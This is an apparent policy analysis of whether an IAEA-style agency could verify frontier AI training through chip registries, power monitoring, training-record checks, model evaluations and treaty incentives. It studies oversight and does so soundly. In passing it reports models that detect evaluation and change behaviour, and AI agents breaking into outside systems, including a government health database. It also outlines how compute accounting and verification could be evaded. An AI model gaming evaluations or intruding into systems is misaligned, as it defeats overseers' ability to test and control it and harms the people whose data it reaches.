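1. The IAEA can watch over nuclear material because the material is scarce, physical, measurable and necessary for a bomb.
2. Advanced AI chips are scarce, physical, measurable and necessary for training a frontier model.
3. So an agency could watch over chips as the IAEA watches over uranium and plutonium, and would then know who is able to train a frontier model.

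### How far chips resemble uranium

The comparison with nuclear controls works best on the scarcity of suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, lists dual-use goods that its members control. Belfield notes that each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names some of the chip suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory, which three companies make. An agency with inspectors at a few dozen sites could count nearly every new chip as it was made.

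This concentration may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that the concentration will give governments enough leverage until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and about 2036 on optimistic ones. The dates depend on how quickly China and others build their own chip industries and developers learn to train large models across scattered sites.

Chips are also physical, and tens of thousands of them running together need a large building and a lot of power and cooling. But chips are not radioactive, so the border detectors that pick up nuclear material would miss them. Nor does a chip removed from a room leave behind anything like the uranium traces that inspectors found in Iran.

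Chips seem easier to account for than nuclear material that comes as powder and sticks to pipes, because they are separate items that can carry serial numbers, like the fuel assemblies at an ordinary reactor. But inspectors would mainly need to know what people do with the chips, and that is harder to check. The chemical make-up of spent nuclear fuel records its time in the reactor, but a chip used to train a frontier model looks the same afterwards as one used to forecast the weather.

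It is also less clear what an inspector should measure. Stewart (2023) objected in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that the routes from AI to catastrophe were much less clear than those from uranium to a bomb. AI agents have since broken into outside systems, so there are now some real incidents to reason from. But there is still no agreed quantity in AI that corresponds to 8 kilograms of plutonium.

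The claim that chips are necessary is the weakest part of the analogy. Training a frontier model requires a great many chips, but the number needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. Better bomb designs reduce the amount of plutonium needed somewhat, but physics sets a minimum. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar minimum or what it would be.

### How many chips a frontier model takes

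The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for counting computing power. Chips of this class each do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. To finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer needs about 29,000 chips. One known cluster of about 200,000 such chips draws about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. At that ratio, 29,000 chips draw about 43 MW.

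If better training methods cut the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of three every year, the developer needs a ninth of the chips after two years. If the factor is six, it needs one thirty-sixth.

| For the same capability | Now | After two years at 3x a year | After two years at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Chips, for a 100-day run | 29,000 | 3,200 | 800 |
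| Power | 43 MW | 4.8 MW | 1.2 MW |

These figures hold the chip constant. Newer chips do more operations per second, so the real number of chips would fall faster.

A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP therefore becomes ineffective fairly quickly. After two years, a developer could train a model as capable as the ones that worried the treaty's drafters with a ninth of the compute, and would not have to report it. Meanwhile, frontier training compute keeps growing. Ansari cites a doubling time of about six months, which is a sixteenfold increase over the same two years. More runs would cross the threshold each year, adding to the agency's work, while it would miss the smaller runs that had caught up with the old frontier.

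Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It has to fall as methods improve if the agency is meant to control a particular capability, but rise if the agency is meant to examine only the newest models. Belfield intends his threshold to rise. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and notes that the EU's AI Act allows updates but sets no formula for them.

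*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the compute threshold over time so that it can halt dangerous training. An expert panel would run a broad set of capability tests on new models. Whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than any before it, the panel would lower the threshold, with a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This is a reasonable way to keep the threshold up to date, but it doesn't help inspectors find the smaller facilities that a lower threshold brings into scope.

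Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that anyone can prevent a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to gain time for states to learn what the newest models can do and prepare defences before the same ability spreads. By the arithmetic above, that time is short. Satellites stop being reliable below roughly 10,000 chips. A run that takes 29,000 chips today would fall below that level in just under a year at 3x and in about seven months at 6x, though an agency that tracked chips well could have longer.

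### Finding and counting the chips

Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 hardware measures from the policy literature and rated how close each is to use. "Deployable" measures have working systems or prototypes, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Measures that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so secret programmes may be further along.

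| Measure | What it could show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | That declared chips are in place | Deployable |
| Power monitoring | That a site computes on a large scale | Deployable; near-term for picking out AI |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Near-term |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term, in software |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations it has done | Requires R&D |
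| Proof of training | That a declared run produced a given model | Requires R&D |
| Joint control of training | That no run starts without every party's approval | Speculative |

Ansari concludes that the measures a treaty needs most are the least mature. This summary is a little too pessimistic, since inspection, power monitoring and registries also score well for a treaty in the same paper. The least mature methods are mainly those for determining what chips are doing, while methods for locating chips are much closer to practical use.

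A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity at the factory and track it through testing, packaging, sale, installation and destruction. This looks feasible for new chips because so few factories make them. Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research group Epoch AI, report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

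If 29,000 chips are the equivalent of one IAEA significant quantity, and each chip is about as good as an H100, the unexplained difference of a million chips comes to about 34 significant quantities, compared with an alarm threshold of thirty at the large reprocessing plant in the Background section. Most of the missing chips are probably held in small numbers by ordinary companies, so the comparison overstates the danger. But it shows that an agency could not start with a complete account of existing chips.

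An agency that knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. A server can estimate the chip's distance by sending it a coded request and timing the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a response within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. Several servers can narrow the location to a region, but not to a building. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run such a scheme for less than a million dollars over several years. At that price it is probably worth having, even though a determined state might find ways to falsify the responses.

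Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare the chips with the registry. They would need no new technology for this, and perhaps not an impossible number of staff. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW. Visiting each twice a year would mean 670 to 2,650 visits, and the IAEA carries out nearly 3,000 field verifications a year. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 MW would bring in 10,000 to 30,000 sites, and even one visit a year to each would be several times the IAEA's present load.

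Inspectors would first have to find undeclared sites. Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, an automatic classifier identified every data centre above 10 MW from satellite images and missed every one below it. This was a single test with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. Differences in cooling are a plausible explanation for the result. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers that look odd on a building of its size, while one with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 can fit into a shipping container.

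A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories, and an electricity meter can't distinguish training a language model from running a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Small training runs are also similar in power use to many ordinary businesses. Training BLOOM, an open-weight model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW, and millions of commercial customers each draw about that much.

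The strictest proposals would therefore be the hardest to verify. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would cover anyone who can run about 290 chips for 100 days, which takes less than half a megawatt. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their ban at 10^27 FLOP. Reaching that in the same time takes about 290,000 chips and more than 400 MW, which would be hard to overlook. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think that outsiders can rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a state is deliberately hiding, though they expect that one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

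*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. But the two methods support each other. If the agency has counted every chip made since a certain date, a secret site can contain only older chips, which lose value every year as better ones come out.

A large secret project also needs builders, engineers and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. If 200 people know about it and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. In practice, their decisions would not be independent, since a state can choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once. Baker and colleagues nevertheless include whistleblower programmes, interviews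 and national intelligence among their six layers of verification, and consider these three the most ready to use because they need little new technology.

Some of this work can start without an agency. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined which of 24 IAEA tools have a counterpart in AI. She rated a public database of news, company announcements, patents and shipping records as highly feasible, since it needs no one's consent. The IAEA has such a database for its own analysts and updates it twice a day. She rated voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. She gave inventories of the hardware in each data centre a low rating, because no central body exists that could demand them and keep them confidential. Krawec also thinks that the IAEA works because it checks states' own reports, its inspectors' findings and open sources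 against one another. An AI agency could cross-check its sources in the same way, even where it can't use the IAEA's tools.

### Finding out what the chips compute

A data centre with 50,000 chips might be training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or simulating proteins. To tell these uses apart, an agency needs data from the chips or from equipment attached to them.

The most direct way is to have each chip count its own operations. The H100 already has counters that can do this, but they were designed to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them too easy for an unwilling owner to manipulate. One alternative spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Another puts a separate processor in a sealed casing next to the chip, where it can monitor everything that goes in and out. Ansari prefers the sealed casing for treaties and the existing counters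 for domestic rules, where the companies cooperate. Neither new design has been built. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began now, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034, which is about when governments would lose their leverage over the chip industry under the pessimistic estimate.

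Baker and colleagues worry more about security. Chip companies have a poor record of building features that their customers cannot break. In 2020, for instance, a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module. A flaw in the silicon usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that technicians could attach to existing chips. Some would record the data passing between chips, and others would measure power draw. Each side would have to examine these devices closely, because they could also be used to spy.

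Chips may not need perfect protection against tampering. A government with a specialised laboratory can take apart one chip and alter it, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive. Ansari suggests aiming for the standard of an IAEA seal, so that tampering at least leaves a trace. The larger danger is that someone builds a weakness into a whole production run at the factory.

With or without such hardware, developers would have to declare their training runs, and inspectors would have to check the declarations. In the usual proposal, the developer saves a copy of the model's parameters at regular intervals during training and records which data it used in between. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, rerun the training for each one on computers they trust, and check whether the result approximately matches the next saved copy.

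Rerunning only a random sample of the training run makes verification affordable. If the run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 50 of them, inspectors who rerun 60 have about a 5 per cent chance (0.95^60) of missing every false one. The work is 6 per cent of the original run, so for a run of 10^26 FLOP they would need about 1,700 chips for 100 days. At $30,000 each, those chips cost about $52 million, and the agency could reuse them. That is a large sum compared with the IAEA's €171 million a year for nuclear verification, but not an impossible one. The method is much worse at detecting small falsifications. If only one of the 1,000 intervals is false, rerunning 60 has a 6 per cent chance of finding it.

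Researchers have shown that a developer might be able to fabricate a training record that passes some of these checks, and Ansari notes that nobody has yet proved any version of the method secure.

Rerunning a declared run also cannot reveal runs that the developer left out. To detect those, Baker and colleagues propose estimating a data centre's total computing and subtracting what its owner declared, a method close to nuclear accountancy. The invented site with 50,000 chips can do about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 5 per cent and the alarm is set at three standard deviations, as in the plutonium example, up to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP could go undeclared without setting it off. That is a quarter of a 10^26 FLOP run, and at a site ten times as large it would be more than two and a half such runs.

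So the method has the same weakness as plutonium accounts at a large plant, and frontier developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. The 5 per cent figure is a guess, since nobody has built the sensors. An agency could also use software to classify what a data centre is doing from its power and network use. Ansari reports that one such classifier was 95 per cent accurate when users cooperated. Suppose it misses 5 per cent of AI training jobs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other jobs. If 10 of every 1,000 large jobs are AI training, it will flag about 10 jobs correctly and about 50 by mistake.

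### Testing the finished model

Even if all of this works and the agency knows which models exist and how their developers trained them, it still has to find out whether the models are dangerous. The obvious way is to evaluate them, as AI security and safety institutes already do with some frontier models.

An evaluation is better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. Inspectors who get a model to break into a well-defended test network have shown that it has that ability, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may have prompted it badly or given it worse tools than a criminal would use. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a compute threshold as the main trigger because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of.

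Testing also has a statistical limit. If a model behaves well in each of n independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/n of such cases. After 3,000 trials without misbehaviour, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, which would mean a thousand failures a day for a model that handles a million similar requests daily.

Even this assumes that a model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and argues that full access to the parameters and training records does not solve the problem. Nuclear material does not react to being tested, and this may be the hardest difference between nuclear and AI inspection to overcome by technical means.

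### Whether controlling chips misses the point

Many critics think that chips are simply the wrong thing to watch, because the dangerous object is software. Someone who steals plutonium leaves its owner with less of it, but a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. (Ansari mentions, as a small consolation, that files of this size are somewhat easier to notice on their way out of a network.)

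Defenders of chip controls reply that the controls take effect before there is a model to copy. They also argue that using a stolen model on a large scale takes many chips, so a registry would still limit what a thief could do with it. A registry could limit uses that need thousands of copies at once, but it would do little to stop someone from using a single copy for help with a weapon.

Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so an agency could act only before release, by requiring evaluations. Users can also remove the developer's protections after release, so inspectors would have to test the model without them. Governments would have to decide whether the benefits of open models justify this risk, and India and others hold strong views on this.

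Others object that compute is a poor measure of danger even before anyone copies anything. A small model trained on the right biological data might be riskier than a huge one that writes advertisements, and Ansari cites research finding serious risks in models far below current thresholds. Developers can also use a large model to train a much smaller one with similar abilities. Belfield accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but points out that compute is known in advance, while developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when someone may already be able to steal it. On this view, crossing a threshold only prompts a closer look, much as a large cash deposit prompts a bank to ask questions. This seems right, provided that nobody treats a model below the threshold as safe.

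After the main training run, developers also fine-tune models, which usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, and give them more time to reason when they answer, which takes no extra training. MIRI's draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for this later training. At the rate used above, that is 29 chips running for 100 days, far too few to find from outside. Inspectors might have a better chance inside a declared data centre, but this much compute would fall within the margin of error of the accounts.

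Developers may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Testing products on sale would miss this use. The reply to this objection is stronger, because an accounting of all large-scale chip use covers internal work as well as public services. Baker and colleagues also suggest evaluating models at regular intervals during training instead of waiting for release. Both ideas depend on monitoring equipment that does not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

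### Secrets and expertise

Companies have good reason to fear that an inspector from a rival country might steal a frontier model's parameters and the methods behind it, which are worth billions. The IAEA has the same problem with the designs of nuclear plants, although a plant itself is harder to steal than a model.

Baker and colleagues describe two ways around this. One uses a feature called confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted and releases it only to a program that both sides have approved. The inspectors' tests and the model go in, and only a short result comes out, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with the developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy group. The other uses a small cluster of computers in a guarded room. The inspectors supply the machines and make sure nobody tampers with them, while the developer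 controls every cable and searches everyone who leaves.

Confidential computing on AI chips has so far worked on only one chip at a time, according to Ansari, while frontier training uses tens of thousands. Nvidia has said it will extend the feature. The guarded room is cruder but could probably be ready sooner. With either method, the less inspectors learn, the harder it is for them to follow up on an odd result, so an agency would have to settle in advance how much it may ask.

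An agency would find it harder to supply expertise than to keep secrets. IAEA inspectors need training to count fuel and check seals, but they don't have to be better physicists than the people who run the reactor. Judging whether a new AI model could deceive its users or design a virus may take people as good as those who built it, and the companies pay such people very well. Rost argues that oversight requires an overseer who can independently evaluate what is being overseen, and expects this to fail as AI systems become more capable than people. The evidence is thin. It consists of one analyst's ratings of six cases, and Rost acknowledges that weak institutions may explain the pattern as well as capable models do.

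An agency could reduce the problem by shifting the burden of proof. In Belfield's plan, the developer's risk assessment could be a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, like the one required of a nuclear power plant. Finding a hole in an argument is usually easier than writing a sound one, so the inspectors could be slightly less expert than the developer. They could also get help from AI systems, if they had reason to trust them. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build verification methods that hold up against highly capable AI.

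Other tasks don't require inspectors to judge the model or understand why it behaves as it does. They can count chips, confirm that a required test took place, and compare a declared run with a sample of its records. If these checks leave too much doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the agency order the chips switched off and keep checking that they stay off. An inspector needs a power meter and access to the building to check this.

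## Whether states would accept and obey such an agency

An AI agency would work only if states joined it, kept its rules, and faced consequences when they broke them. Nearly every state has joined the nuclear system, and most members have kept its rules, probably because most of them never wanted a bomb. Consequences have been much less reliable, since they depended on what the great powers wanted at the time. An AI agency would have trouble even getting states to join. The American government rejected global governance of AI in 2026, and most of the leading models are American.

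### Four nuclear cases

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Through the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the fuel where it should be. Their reports were accurate, but Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium in buildings it had not declared, some of them on the same site. The agency discovered this only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had ordered it to open its sites. The agency's Board found Iraq in breach that July. Over the next few years, inspectors removed Iraq's highly enriched uranium and destroyed the equipment, which the government had little choice but to allow after its defeat.

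In March 2003 the IAEA's Director General told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The finding was correct, but the United States and its allies invaded about two weeks later.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples taken by IAEA inspectors showed that it had done so several times, so it might have more plutonium than it had admitted. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding waste from the separation. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA Board reported the case to the Security Council on 1 April, less than a year after the first inspection.

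The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. In October 1994 the United States promised to arrange two power reactors and deliveries of fuel oil in return for a freeze on the plutonium programme, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed late in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced again that it was leaving the NPT, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test. Early detection probably delayed the bomb by several years, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

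South Africa stayed outside the NPT while it built six bombs, so the IAEA had no right to look for them and did not find them. The government dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. It joined the treaty in July 1991 but admitted to the bombs only in March 1993. To establish that it had kept no uranium back, inspectors worked through years of operating records from the enrichment plant and compared what the plant could have produced with what the government had declared. They found no sign that any uranium was missing.

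The South African case is good evidence that inspection works, but only where a government wants to prove its innocence. An AI agency might be able to carry out similar inspections fairly soon for a state or developer that willingly opened its records.

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970. In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant, and over the next few years inspectors confirmed that the country had hidden much of its nuclear work. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach in 2005 and sent the case to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions from December 2006. After years of negotiation, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its programme and accept unusually extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed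 its own sanctions. From 2019 Iran broke the limits one after another.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough by the agency's measure for about ten bombs if enriched further. The Board found Iran in breach again on 12 June. Israel began bombing the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. The agency's findings for 2025, which went to the Board in June 2026, had a gap because inspectors lacked access to several plants. The bombing may have set the programme back, but it also left outsiders knowing less about the uranium.

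### Agreeing on the facts and fighting anyway

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), by the CIGI researcher Akash Wasil, bases its reading of the nuclear record mainly on Iran. Wasil points out that enforcement depends on individual states, above all the great powers, so an agreement can fail because a major power changes its government, even if the inspectors have done nothing wrong.

Wasil finds the same weakness in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has stronger inspection rights on paper. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another with 12 hours' notice, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. In 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges for breaking the ban on chemical weapons, but Russia supported Syria in the Security Council, which took no tougher measures. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used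 chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW opened no official investigation, according to Wasil.

He still thinks such bodies are worth having. They provide technical findings that rival governments can use, and states often comply for decades between crises. He thinks an AI agreement should aim to give researchers time to learn how to build advanced systems safely, not to delay them for ever. Researchers might have 10, 30 or 50 years, depending on geopolitics, enforcement and technical breakthroughs, and nobody knows how long they would need. By this standard the eight-year freeze in North Korea was a partial success, though whether eight years would be enough for AI depends on what researchers did with them.

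In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written during the bombing of Iran, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that such an agency would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. He thinks the real IAEA largely has comparable access and a reputation for neutrality. Hardly anyone doubted its main findings about Iran, yet they did not prevent a war, because inspectors can settle how much uranium a country has without resolving whether its neighbours should tolerate it. Brundage considers it plausible that the 2015 nuclear deal would have prevented the war if it had survived.

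Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and a decision is much harder to inspect than an enrichment plant. He expects similar gaps in inspecting AI. Inspectors might track the ten largest data centres but not the largest thousand, and might never learn that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing down automated research.

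He also worries about time. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments could respond if it broke the rules. Some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or less, though he stresses that nobody knows. The Security Council took no serious action against North Korea within a year, so it would be of little use against something that happens in a week.

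Even so, Brundage favours an AI agency, because nearly all governments want to avoid certain dangers, such as AI systems that escape control or help terrorists make biological weapons. Common minimum rules on these dangers would assure each government that its rivals were taking basic precautions. This is probably the most realistic purpose for an agency, since states would be doing what most of them say they want anyway. The rules would cover only the most obvious dangers, though, and states would still quarrel over who gets ahead in AI.

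### When cheating pays

A simple calculation shows how much inspectors have to detect before a state is better off complying. Let G be what the state gains if a secret project succeeds, L the penalty it expects if someone catches it, and p the chance that someone does. Suppose that detection also stops the project. Cheating then brings a gain of G with probability 1 − p and a loss of L with probability p, for an average of:

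(1 − p)G − pL

The state complies if this is zero or less. Rearranged, that means:

p ≥ G/(G + L)

If a state would gain 100 by breaking the rules and face a penalty of 150 if caught, the chance of detection must be at least 100/250, or 40 per cent, to deter it. (These numbers, like the others in the table, are only illustrative.) If the state has an ally with a veto, so that the Council would impose the penalty only one time in five, the expected penalty if caught falls to 30. The chance of detection must then be at least 100/130, or 77 per cent, nearly twice as high as before.

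| Situation, with a gain of 100 | Expected penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty is certain | 150 | 40% |
| A veto makes the penalty unlikely | 30 | 77% |
| A veto is likely, but exporters cut off chips, at a cost of 50 | 80 | 56% |
| The penalty is certain, but detection doesn't stop the project | 150 | 67% |
| A veto is likely, and detection doesn't stop the project | 30 | Impossible |

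The last two rows are closer to the North Korean case. A state that can carry on after being caught keeps the gain, G, whether or not it is detected. It therefore complies only if pL, the probability of being caught times the expected penalty once caught, is at least G. If L is smaller than G, even perfect inspection won't deter the state.

Quicker violations are also harder to deter. Suppose that inspectors and spies have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a secret project in any given year. Over a five-year weapons programme, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent, which is just enough to deter a state if the penalty is certain. An illegal training run that takes one year faces only a 10 per cent chance. To deter it equally well, the agency would have to make detection within a year about four times as likely.

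The gain is the hardest number to estimate. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting supremacy might put G at 1,000, in which case a penalty of 150 deters it only if the chance of detection is at least 87 per cent. A government that thinks superintelligence would escape everyone's control has no reason to build it, and mainly wants to know that others aren't building it. A shared view of the danger could therefore improve compliance more than better sensors would.

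States can also limit the effect of a veto. Under the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 Iran deal, any party to the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member friendly to Iran therefore could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, as the resolution provided. Russia and China called this invalid, so enforcement was incomplete.

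An AI treaty could contain such a clause for most of its members, but this would be harder for the United States and China, which would both have to agree in advance to sanctions against themselves that they could not veto. Each can instead threaten to resume its own development if it catches the other cheating. American and Soviet arms control rested on this kind of threat. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases, with no international agency and no penalty except the end of the treaty. This is probably a better model than the IAEA for the two leading AI powers.

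### What a state gets for letting inspectors in

Most states accepted nuclear inspectors as part of a bargain, not because they feared punishment. They agreed to give up nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. In return, Article IV of the NPT recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to exchanging equipment and knowledge. The five nuclear-weapon states also undertook, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and many of the other states complain that they have not done so.

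Exporters strengthened the bargain. Since 1992 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a country without comprehensive safeguards, so a government that wanted nuclear power had a practical reason to admit inspectors. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to make an exception for India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. Large countries with large markets can apparently get access to nuclear trade on easier terms.

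An AI agency couldn't simply copy this bargain, because the NPT exempts the leading powers from compulsory inspection. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States and China. An agency that exempted these two countries would mostly be inspecting countries with no frontier developers, so it would have to begin with the United States and China, both of which the NPT exempts.

The agency could offer the other countries chips and computing power, as in Belfield's plan and the regional pools that participants discussed in Bridgetown. It could also offer access to frontier models, help testing them in local languages, and early warning when a new model turns out to be good at breaking into common software. Countries can already get a lot without accepting inspectors, so the agency's offer has to be better. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and American and Chinese companies compete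 to sell access to closed ones.

States might be more willing to accept an agency that offered reliable access to AI models. In June 2026 a directive from the US government led the developer Anthropic to disable two of its models for 18 days. Customers abroad had no vote in that government, however heavily they relied on the models. Such an interruption could disrupt a hospital or a tax office as badly as a power cut, and a government that feared one might accept reasonable conditions, including some inspection, in return for protection against it.

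The IAEA's reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan is a precedent for such insurance. A member that is keeping its safeguards agreement can buy reactor fuel from the reserve if its usual supply fails for political reasons. An AI counterpart could be a reserve of computing power in several countries, with copies of capable models that users could switch to. It would be harder to run than a uranium store because a model in reserve goes out of date within months and every extra copy gives thieves another target. Developers would also have to hand over copies of their closed models, and the US government would have to allow it. Open-weight models would avoid both difficulties, but countries can store those for themselves.

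States would weigh the benefits of joining against the drawbacks of admitting inspectors to their most valuable companies. A country with no frontier developer would have almost nothing to lose, so even a modest offer might persuade it to join. The United States already has the best chips and models, so an agency could offer it little except assurance about China.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

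The American position had been clear since 12 February, when the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI and the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The result was 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. Lauren Lovelace of the American mission said that the panel went far beyond the UN's mandate and that the United States would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

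The panel can only summarise published research. A government that objects to that much is unlikely to welcome inspectors.

The summer's accidents did not change the American view. In the week of 14 September, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown, President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Guterres asked the countries with the most advanced AI to contact one another and agree on common guardrails, a narrower request than a universal treaty.

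On 23 September France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, convened ministers for the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would make it a matter for the Council. On the same day the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

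China took the opposite side. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, argued for limits and close cooperation on security, and said the other position would help some major powers try to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China has also proposed its own cooperation organization, based in Shanghai. But a country that is behind has more to gain from rules that slow the leader. China's statements in New York also leave open whether it would let foreigners into its data centres, since a government can favour a role for the UN without being ready to do that.

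Two days later the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. According to news reports at the time, Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel lets each side ask the other what has happened, but gives neither the right to check the answer. The agreement is modest, but it matters because these two governments would have to agree before any agency could restrain frontier training.

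At home, the Trump administration chose self-regulation. On 29 September the president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the promises in court. The auditor is the most relevant of these to an international agency, which could start from audits the companies had already commissioned, as the IAEA starts from accounts that national offices keep. Whether outsiders could trust those audits would depend on who chose and paid the auditors.

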